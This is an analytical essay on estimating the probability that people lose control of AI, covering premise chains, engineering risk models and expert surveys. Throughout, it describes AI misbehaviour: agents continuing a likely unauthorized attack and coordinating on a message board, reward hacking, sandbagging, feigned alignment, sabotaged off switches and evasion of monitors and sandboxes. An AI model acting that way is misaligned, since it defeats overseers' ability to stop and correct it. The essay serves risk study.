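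Thorstad thinks that capable language models would understand what people want. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right reasons. Carlsmith had already answered that an agent can understand what people want without pursuing it. The July 2026 incident partly supports Carlsmith's point, since some agents recognised that the attack was probably unauthorized and carried on, though others declined. But none of the agents tried to rule anyone, and Thorstad is right that no example so far shows misalignment on the scale a takeover would require.

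### How hard alignment would be

Carlsmith gives two main reasons to expect unintended objectives. The first is that what developers can measure may differ from what they want, which is the cause of reward hacking. The second is that a system may learn the wrong objective even if the measure is perfect. For example, if every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, a system may learn to look for green arrows rather than the exit.

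Testing may not expose the problem. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to slow the reproduction of simulated organisms, so he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted those that reproduced quickly. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing during the test. Most other technologies, such as aeroplanes, don't adapt to pass their safety tests.

Thorstad objects that most such examples involve very simple systems, and that broader training leaves less room for odd objectives. Carlsmith gives the premise a probability of only 40%, because it requires more than imperfect alignment. The flawed systems must also look good enough to deploy, and must meet situations in which they would seek power. Developers might avoid this by limiting what a system can do, monitoring it, and training hard against any power-seeking they observe. But such training may change only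 the behavior that people observe. For example, a system that loses points for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that people detect.

Cheating by capable language models makes the premise look somewhat stronger than it did in 2021. But cheating rates vary so widely between models that developers' choices probably have a large effect.

### From deployment to disempowerment

A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and companies have strong reasons to avoid an accident of that size. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly, not counting cancelled orders. Carlsmith also expects "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people in time. He still gives the fourth premise 65%, because a dangerous system can be extremely useful. He compares such a system to engineered chimpanzees in a laboratory that are cleverer than people and would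 take power if they could, but will design vaccines in return for food and entertainment. In a pandemic, somebody would use them. If more organisations had such chimpanzees, it would be more likely that one was careless, and the careful ones would fall behind. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, but the response to climate change shows that warnings don't guarantee action.

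Warning shots have begun to occur. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026) lists the takeover of a German wiki and an attempt to deceive developers into approving malicious code. These incidents are evidence that alignment is hard, which supports the third premise, but they have also led OpenAI to pause training and extend its monitoring, which should make the fourth and fifth less likely. A year without such incidents would also be ambiguous evidence, because Carlsmith expects more capable systems to make fewer attempts that people would catch.

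The fifth premise requires a much larger step, from a disaster on the scale of several hurricanes to the end of human control. The systems might need computing power, money or factories that people could deny them, and defenders would have AI systems of their own. Governments have also restrained other technologies, such as human cloning. On the other hand, humans could lose control without any single system winning, just as chimpanzees have no say in human affairs even though no one person rules the world. Misaligned systems could also behave well for years, until other failures had weakened society enough to make a bid for power worthwhile. Carlsmith puts the probability of this step at 40%. The forum post *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* still predicts that developers will fail to identify and detain a rogue superintelligence in time, but reports more hope than a year earlier because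 the dangers now seem more likely to emerge gradually.

Carlsmith spends the least time on the sixth premise, to which he assigns 95%. He doubts the objection that very intelligent systems would discover what is right and build a good world without us, because a machine built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. The remaining 5% also covers the possibility that the AI systems' own lives would have value.

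### How small differences compound

Multiplying probabilities turns modest disagreements about each step into large disagreements about the result. With six steps, giving each a 40% chance yields 0.4% overall, 50% yields 1.6%, 80% yields 26%, and 90% yields 53%. The highest of these results is about 130 times the lowest.

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, which correspond to averages of roughly 46% and 86% per step. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The decimals in "17.42%" are therefore not meaningful. Changing a single step of such a chain by five percentage points would move the total by at least 0.8 points.

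### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance and arrived at an overall chance of 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he won. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses this case to argue that almost any event can be made to look improbable by splitting it into stages. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought its 5% estimate was far too low and suspected that the report made the same mistake.

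Yudkowsky's main point is that people don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine the earlier stages coming true. Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely. In one, AI agents are hard to align and hard to stop, and each of four steps towards disaster has a 90% chance. In the other, each step has a 10% chance. A forecaster who considers each step separately would give each one 50%, which multiplies to about 6%. The correct answer is (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴)/2, or about 33%. Each step that happens is further evidence that we are in the dangerous world, so the later steps should get 82%, 89% and 90%.

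This applies to Carlsmith's chain, because whatever makes alignment hard may also make misaligned systems hard to stop. Anyone who gives the fifth premise 40% has to picture a world where alignment has already proved difficult and AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, but they can easily picture the present world instead. Yudkowsky adds that people avoid extreme probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the final estimate.

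A chain also leaves out other routes to the same result, so Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound. For example, a system might escape before anyone chose to deploy it, and the July 2026 agents did their damage during a test. If there were five independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 23%, much more than his allowance of a percentage point or two.

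Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thinks Carlsmith's framing lowers the estimates. Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong for disaster to happen, but one could also ask what has to go right for humanity to be safe. Lifland compares this with AI safety researcher Nate Soares's complaint that Carlsmith treats the risk as a series of events that must all happen, when it may be more natural to think of many events that could each cause disaster. Suppose safety requires that researchers find a reliable way to align AI systems, that every leading developer uses it, and that it keeps working as the systems improve. At 80% each, the chance of safety is 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of failure. With this framing, the same reluctance to give extreme answers makes the risk look larger instead of smaller.

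Carlsmith tried to check for such effects. A version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also gives about 5%, as do versions framed in terms of avoiding catastrophe. But he had grown used to the original six premises, so the agreement is weak evidence. He also pointed out in the discussion of the draft that leaving a claim undivided can hide how many conditions it depends on. The division into steps is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument but includes a separate condition that AI systems know whether they are in training or in use.

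Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Yudkowsky's example proves less than it may seem to. Commenters on his essay added that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, often broke questions into stages. They also said that calling the practice a fallacy lets people dismiss an estimate without finding the error in it.

### Or does the story make it look too large?

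A detailed story can feel more probable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable. "An agent escapes, rents servers and blackmails a power company" may sound more likely than "an agent escapes", but it can't be. Someone who reads Carlsmith's chain as a story may find that each step follows naturally from the last and forget how many other ways things could go.

Carlsmith has this doubt about his own work. The scenario strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also discusses it mostly with friends and colleagues who are far more worried about AI than most people. He tried to allow for this in his figures but had no principled way to decide how much to lower them.

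Writing out the steps and multiplying their probabilities is a partial remedy, since it makes a reader notice what the story requires. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that a large number of controversial steps is a reason to doubt a prediction of doom. In his view Trump's stages were different, because a candidate who had passed the first three would very probably pass the rest. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but replies that people can believe they have taken the earlier steps into account when they haven't.

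How far each side is right depends on how closely the premises are connected. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises all depend on how well people can understand and restrain systems more capable than themselves, so it is easy to set the probabilities of the later ones too low. The sixth is an ethical question largely separate from the others, so multiplying by its probability is unlikely to introduce the same error.

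## Estimates from engineering risk models

Carlsmith's chain of premises follows one main route to disaster. Safety engineers use models that cover many routes and give each safeguard its own probability of failing, because some standards are too strict to test directly. American aviation rules, for instance, require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. A June 2026 study applied these methods to loss of control over AI and estimated its probability at 12.8% by 2070.

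### Trees, bow-ties and simulations

A fault tree starts from one undesired event, called the top event, and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose the top event is an agent escaping its sandbox unnoticed. This requires the sandbox to fail and the monitor to miss the escape. The sandbox fails if its software has a flaw (1%) or if someone has set it up wrongly (2%). If these two faults are independent, the sandbox fails with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%. If the monitor misses one escape in ten, the top event has a probability of about 0.3%.

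An event tree works forward from something that has already gone wrong. Once the agent has escaped, there might be a 90% chance that an alarm goes off and, if it does, an 80% chance that staff stop the agent within an hour. The tree then has three endings: a quick stop (72%), an alarm with a slow response (18%) and no alarm (10%).

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of both methods, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts. The study estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by breaking the accident down into smaller failures.

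A bow-tie diagram, common in the chemical industry, joins the fault tree on the left to the event tree on the right, with the top event in the middle. Preventive barriers on the left are meant to keep threats from causing the top event, and mitigative barriers on the right are meant to limit the harm afterwards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the top event is people losing effective control of a powerful agent. The preventive barriers include limits on computing power, and the mitigative barriers include an internationally coordinated shutdown.

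The probabilities in these diagrams are uncertain, and Monte Carlo simulation estimates how much that uncertainty affects the result. An analyst gives each input a range, such as 1% to 6% for the sandbox's failure rate. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the top event's probability, and repeats this thousands of times. More repetitions give a more precise estimate of the spread of results, but they don't correct for ranges that were wrong to begin with.

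### The 12.8% estimate

The June 2026 study uses a bow-tie model with six threats on the left. Each threat has a starting probability, which is multiplied by the failure probabilities of the barriers on its path. The table shows the study's most likely value for each input.

| Threat | Starting probability | Barriers and their chances of failing | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 15% | Sandboxing 60%, limits on computing power 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.6% |
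| Power-seeking | 18% | Tests and audits 50%, international governance 55%, limits on computing power 40% | 2.0% |
| An AI that only pretends to be aligned | 20% | Training to accept correction 60%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.7% |
| Values that people can no longer change | 12% | Oversight protocols 55%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.5% |
| Sabotaged off switches | 14% | Hardware failsafes 65%, spare off switches 60%, limits on computing power 40% | 2.2% |
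| Malicious use | 10% | Licensing and access controls 45%, international governance 55% | 2.5% |

The contributions add up to about 12.4%. The study then gives each input a lowest, most likely and highest value and runs 1,000 simulations. The median is 12.8%, and 90% of the results lie between 11.3% and 14.4%.

Adding the contributions is correct only if no two threats occur together, as the study assumes. But an agent that seeks power has a good reason to sabotage its off switch, so those two threats could occur together. The highest values of the six starting probabilities also add up to 128%, which is impossible for events that exclude one another. The assumption has little effect on the result, since treating the threats as independent gives 11.8%.

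The source of the inputs is a bigger problem. The study describes them as values from expert literature, but according to its own notes, the cited work often contains no such figure. The range for sandboxing rests partly on informal games in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. One basis for the 45% failure rate of alignment techniques is Carlsmith's 40% for his premise that aligned systems would be much harder to build, which is a judgment about difficulty, not a failure rate. It is unclear how a survey's median answer of 5% for the risk of extinction implies 18% for power-seeking, as the study claims. The study then presents its agreement with expert estimates as support for the result, although many of its inputs come from those same estimates.

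The right side of the bow-tie contains a plainer mistake. The study concludes from an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 that safeguards would keep the harm fairly low even if people lost control, but its formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the same inputs give about 14, which is off the scale because the study adds up the scores for six overlapping consequences. The inputs for single consequences are easier to interpret. They imply a 23% chance that a loss of control would lead to human marginalization, disempowerment or extinction, which puts the probability of such an outcome by 2070 at about 2.9%.

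### Why the interval is too narrow

The study's interval of about three percentage points is very narrow for a forecast to 2070, and its own sensitivity test produces much wider ranges. Varying only the starting probabilities of the six threats, from their lowest to their highest values, gives results from 8.2% to 17.9%. Varying the barriers' failure rates as well widens the range to between 4.3% and 30%.

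The simulation almost never produces such results because it draws each of its 23 inputs independently, so a high value on one path is usually offset by a low value on another. Independent draws would be reasonable if the inputs were unrelated, but one team derived all of them from a handful of sources. If those sources overstate how well sandboxes work, they probably overstate how well off switches work too.

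The study also treats a barrier that appears on several paths as if it were a separate device on each. Alignment techniques, for example, appear on three paths. Suppose they either work on all three or fail on all three, with a 45% chance of failure. The total risk is then 6.6% if they work and 19.5% if they fail. The average is still 12.4%, but both figures are far outside the study's interval.

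#### Barriers that fail together

Sharing a barrier between paths widens the range without changing the average, but the average rises when barriers on the same path share a weakness. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the external power and a tsunami then flooded the backup generators. An analyst who had multiplied the two failure rates as if the failures were independent would have badly underestimated the chance of losing both.

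Suppose there are six threats, each with a probability of 15%, and no two can occur together. Each has three barriers in its way, and each barrier fails half the time. If the barriers fail independently, the chance of losing control is

6 × 0.15 × 0.5³ ≈ 11%

If all three always fail together, it is

6 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 45%

Each individual barrier is the same in both calculations, so testing the barriers one at a time would not show which answer is right.

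With the study's own inputs, the estimate would likewise rise from 12.4% to 38% if the barriers' failures on each path overlapped as much as their individual failure rates allow. Dependence can also lower a risk. If a company designs a monitor to catch the escapes that its sandbox is likely to miss, the two will fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For AI agents, though, dependence is more likely to raise the risk, because a model that is very good at computer security threatens several barriers at once. The study acknowledges that correlated failures could make its estimate too low, but it still describes the narrow interval as a sign of robustness.

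Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume that their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Modelers keep making it because the alternative is to estimate a correlation for every pair of inputs, usually without data. Five inputs have ten pairs, and the 23 inputs on the left of the June bow-tie have 253.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can often represent dependence with far fewer numbers. It is a diagram of events joined by arrows, and the probability of each event depends on the events with arrows leading to it. If several barriers share a weakness, the analyst adds the cause of that weakness and draws an arrow from it to each barrier.

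In the example with six threats, let the cause be how good the agents are at computer security. Suppose they are equally likely to be strong or weak at it, and that each barrier fails 80% of the time against strong agents and 20% against weak ones. Each barrier still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all three fail is

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.26

and the chance of losing control is 0.9 × 0.26, or about 23%. The network can also learn from events. If the first barrier fails, the agents are probably strong, and the chance that the next one will fail rises from 50% to 68%.

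In a Bayesian network, an event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, can require 1,024 separate probabilities. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't represent feedback, such as a developer tightening a sandbox after an escape and the agent then changing its approach.

#### The method of December 2025

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has built the fullest method of this kind. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set it out in six steps:

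1. Choose scenarios that represent the risk. For cyberattacks, each scenario combines a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which the attackers have no useful AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, mainly scores on benchmarks.
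5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the answers in a Bayesian network and run a Monte Carlo simulation.

In the fifth step, experts suppose that a given benchmark task is the hardest one the AI can solve. For each quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They discuss their answers and then estimate again. The simulation takes all its inputs from one expert at a time, so a pessimist's high figures don't cancel against an optimist's low ones. This avoids one of the faults of the June bow-tie. The method still leaves out some dependencies, such as the likelihood that more attackers would try a crime once it became easier.

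*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and then revise them. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates while playing five different experts.

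In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage. It fell in the other two partly because of how the simulated experts made their estimates. Some estimates for a world without AI had long tails of very costly attacks, and the simulated experts tended to replace these with narrower ranges, which lowered the average. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' figures implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider the comparisons between scenarios more useful.

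Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray, warn that using a language model as an expert is also circular, because the model is the same kind of system whose risk is being estimated. This would be a particular problem in a risk model of loss of control, where one possible cause is that AI systems mislead people about what they can do.

### Why nobody has a comparable model for losing control

Murray and colleagues think their method could be extended to loss of control because it too involves an actor, a series of steps and measurable harm, but so far they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Criminals broke into computers long before they had AI, so an analyst can start from records of past attacks and estimate how much AI adds. Loss of control over AI agents has no such starting point because it can't happen without AI. The cyber models have the same difficulty with entirely new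 kinds of attack, since multiplying zero past attempts by any increase still gives zero.

Cybersecurity also has an agreed vocabulary. The nine scenarios use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. If the attacker fails at any tactic in a scenario, the attack stops. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent catalogue for loss of control and point to a lack of historical precedents. Two teams could therefore build models with entirely different steps, and their results would be hard to compare.

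Benchmarks are another obstacle because they measure only capability. That may be enough when a human criminal intends the harm, but a loss of control also depends on the agent's propensities. Murray and colleagues add that testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, perhaps because the model deliberately performs badly. One such error would lower the estimates in every scenario, and they expect uncertainty about it to outweigh uncertainty about any other input.

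The incidents of summer 2026 supply some of the missing evidence. For instance, an analyst could use the records of the July attack to estimate how long a monitor takes to notice a coordinated group of agents. But a few incidents can't validate a model of a catastrophe. Analysts can check a flood model against flood records, but the event that would test a model of losing control is the one it is meant to help people avoid. The workshop's partial remedies include testing single parts of a model by experiment and checking whether its conclusions hold when the inputs change.

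Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the total risk but both show that better monitoring would reduce it more than licensing would, which is useful to someone choosing between the two measures. The June study's ranking of safeguards doesn't yet help with such choices. Access controls come last in its sensitivity test largely because they appear on only one of the six paths, and every barrier's range extends the same ten percentage points either side of its most likely value.

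Models built from scenarios also tend to omit some risks. If the scenarios cover only part of the danger, their combined risk is closer to a lower limit than a best estimate. Such a figure may be acceptable for comparing safeguards but not for showing that a system is safe enough to release.

### Systems that adapt to their safeguards

Even a model with all the right correlations would use a fixed failure rate for each barrier. A fixed rate suits a valve, which faces no adversary, but Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers learn from failure. Suppose an attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past a barrier. A hundred attempts at that rate have a 9.5% chance of at least one success. If the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance by 0.1 percentage points, the figure is over 99%. The agents in July 2026 shared what they learned on a message board, so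 a failure by one could help hundreds of others.

Barrett and colleagues argue that traditional methods of hazard analysis work best when accidents come from broken parts and the system doesn't learn or develop new abilities. A system that contains AI may learn and develop new abilities, and it can become dangerous even when every part works as designed. Steve Barrett, who led this work, also helped build the cyber models, so the two approaches don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

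Their alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson developed for safety-critical industries. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not anything broke. Its method of analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), has four steps. First, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, showing who gives orders to what and what information comes back. Third, they ask how each order could be unsafe, whether because it is missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for what could cause these unsafe orders.

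In the July incident, the critical order, to stop the runs, came more than a week late. An analyst who asked what OpenAI's staff would need to know before giving that order might have found the gaps in monitoring and communication that delayed it, though estimating a failure rate for any of them would be hard.

Barrett and colleagues offer tables of causes rather than a numerical estimate. One version, for people who run a particular system, works back from a hazard to what might produce it. Another, for people who make rules, starts from a property of AI, such as deception, and shows what it could lead to. Some of the causes involve the AI's behavior. For example, it might claim that the person ordering it to stop is an impostor. Others involve human decisions. A company may depend on a system too much to switch it off, or a government may relax a rule because it mistakes a few lucky years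 for evidence of safety.

The tables cover only one simple arrangement, in which people supervise a working system that contains AI. Barrett and colleagues leave out training, AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and interactions among agents, so their analysis would not cover the July message board. They tried the tables on one invented case, an intelligence agency's agent that searches chats for bomb threats, and did not compare the results with those of other methods. They also say the framework isn't meant for deciding whether to train or release a more capable system.

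A probability would be most useful for that decision, and a list of causes can't replace one. The list could still improve a numerical model, because a fault tree with independent barriers leaves out any cause that makes several orders unsafe. An analyst could add such a cause to a Bayesian network as a shared cause, but would still have to estimate its probability.

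## What experts and forecasters say when asked

Many inputs to the engineering models came from expert opinion, which surveys collect directly. Few surveys ask about loss of control itself, and most ask about its possible results, such as mass death or extinction. Those could also happen while people were fully in control of their AI systems.

### Deaths and damage

The most recent large exercise is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for a slow scenario,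 in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

With slow progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. Combining the two sets of estimates requires a probability for each scenario. If rapid progress had a 30% chance and slow progress 70%, the figure for 2100 would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. However, actual progress may well fall between the two scenarios.

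The question is about deaths, so it leaves out any loss of control that kills fewer people. It probably also includes some disasters that people cause on purpose with obedient AI systems.

The same institute had asked about a catastrophe of this size in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing one by 2100, and the median AI expert 12%. The experts' 12% is higher than both 2026 medians, though one would expect an overall estimate to lie between the slow and rapid figures. It came from only 30 AI experts, and LEAP draws on a different and broader group, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

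Forecasts are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. LEAP's ninth wave also included a question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event occurs, there is an even chance it will occur by 2035. For the experts, that implies a probability of about 31% by then.

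Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Some of these events would involve a loss of control. But if faulty software crashed a hospital network and engineers switched the software off within an hour, the crash would meet few definitions of loss of control.

A study with 272 AI experts in late 2025 set its threshold for a catastrophe between these two. It required more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one between 2025 and 2030. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that combines misalignment and deception with weapons development and cyberattacks. MIT's *Prioritizing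 the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that these judgments assume current trajectories continue. They are compatible with LEAP's much lower figures for 2030 because the study counts a loss of just over $100 billion as a catastrophe.

### AI "outside human control"

The survey question closest to loss of control comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 111 American security specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most had worked for the US government or still did. Asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years, they gave a median answer of 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and answers clustered towards the two ends, so 33% was not a typical answer.

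The event is also vague. The web page for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* describes it as AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which is much stronger than AI operating outside control. The 33% figure is a median, meaning that at least half of respondents put the probability at 33% or more, but the page wrongly says that 33% of respondents expected the event.

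The same people were far less worried about extinction. More than half put the chance that AI would cause it within 50 years below 1%, and only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Many of them must therefore think that AI could operate outside human control without killing everyone. Even so, 56 of them gave figures for both the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk society should accept, and 61% of those 56 put the risk at or above their own limit.

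Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks, and warn that the sample may contain too many people already interested in AI risk. But the survey closed the day before Hugging Face disclosed the July breach, so the disclosure could not have influenced the answers.

### Extinction and disempowerment

People who work on AI safety give much higher figures for the worst outcomes. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, attendees estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

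The question doesn't mention AI, so nuclear war counts too. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still strongly influenced it. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. The organisers had invited people concerned with existential risk, so most of them presumably already considered it serious.

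For a broader group of specialists, the main source is the survey that the research organisation AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each researcher received one of three questions at random:

- The first asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%.
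- The second asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause such an outcome. The median was 10%.
- The third repeated the first question but limited it to the next 100 years. The median was again 5%.

The second question comes closest to loss of control, but it covers only losses that end in extinction or something similarly permanent. Its median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the first question, even though the outcome it describes is one way for the first outcome to happen and so can't be more likely. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. The two groups' answers were also similar, with 51% of researchers giving at least 10% on the second question and 47% on the first. Because people favour round numbers, that small difference in the share of researchers was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

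Wording made a much larger difference to forecasts of when AI will match people. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they did not give the same chance to every occupation being fully automatable until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' view that speculative scenarios distract society from harms AI already does, such as discrimination. This objection concerns the survey's subject more than its median estimate of 5%. A more direct objection to the estimate is that only 15% of the invited researchers responded. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, replies that the invitation did not mention risk, that about 95% of those who started the survey reached the end, and that researchers who had thought little about the subject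 gave the same median. This is a good answer to the concern that worried researchers produced the result, but it doesn't show that researchers who have thought little about a question can answer it well.

By contrast, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from a survey with open questions that most researchers are not concerned about existential threats. In one set of answers, 8.8% raised misinformation and 7.1% raised job losses. The two results can both be right, since someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still mention jobs first when asked an open question.

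AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026. The available results from the best-known survey of AI researchers therefore predate the widespread use of agents.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament separately estimated the risk of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing this by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. When some of the same forecasters assumed in a follow-up survey that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%.

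Self-selected audiences can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the first AI Impacts question for people attending an event at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected estimates from 241 language models. The median was 10%, and 90% of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Almost all the models gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Their agreement is weak evidence, because they were trained on overlapping collections of human writing, which probably included the surveys above.

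The table puts the main human answers together. All are medians except the 21.5%, which is the figure reported for the whole group.

| Who answered | Event asked about | Answer | How close to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | A possible result of it |
| LEAP panel and public, May–June 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% | Includes many ordinary failures |
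| 111 US security practitioners, April–July 2026 | AI operating outside human control within ten years | 33% | Very close, but vague |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | Includes permanent loss, but also disasters without AI |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities, 2025–2030 | 21.5% | Mixed with deliberate misuse |
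| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI, no date | 5% | Includes permanent loss |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | The same outcome, caused by inability to control AI | 10% | Permanent loss only |
| Tournament forecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% | A possible result of it |
| Tournament forecasters, 2022 | AI reducing humanity below 5,000 people by 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% | Extinction only |

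### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

Most survey respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly, but the 2022 tournament offered prizes for well-argued explanations. For forecasts beyond 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster predicted the answers of both the superforecasters and the experts.

Suppose a forecaster believes that a catastrophe has a 10% chance, but expects the superforecasters' median to be 2% and the experts' to be 12%. If both predictions are right, the forecaster scores well, and would score just as well if their own estimate were 0.1% or 60%. The method rewards knowing what other people think, in the hope that people who know this are also better judges of the risk. Hadshar cites evidence that high scorers do better at short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether they also do better at forecasts that reach to 2100.

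The high scorers gave lower estimates. Among superforecasters, the top fifth gave a median probability of 1.82% for a catastrophe by 2100, slightly below the 2.13% for the whole group. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave 3%, compared with 12% for the whole group. This is only a weak reason to trust the lower estimates, because reciprocal scores may not measure judgment about the future and the top fifth of the experts was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage in these scores also came entirely from predicting one another, perhaps because they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

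LEAP sometimes asks its panelists to forecast what the panel itself will come to believe, which makes a distant question answerable. In the eighth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Organisers could likewise ask whether most panelists will agree by 2035 that people have lost control of some AI system. The panel's view would then decide the answer, though the panel could still be wrong.

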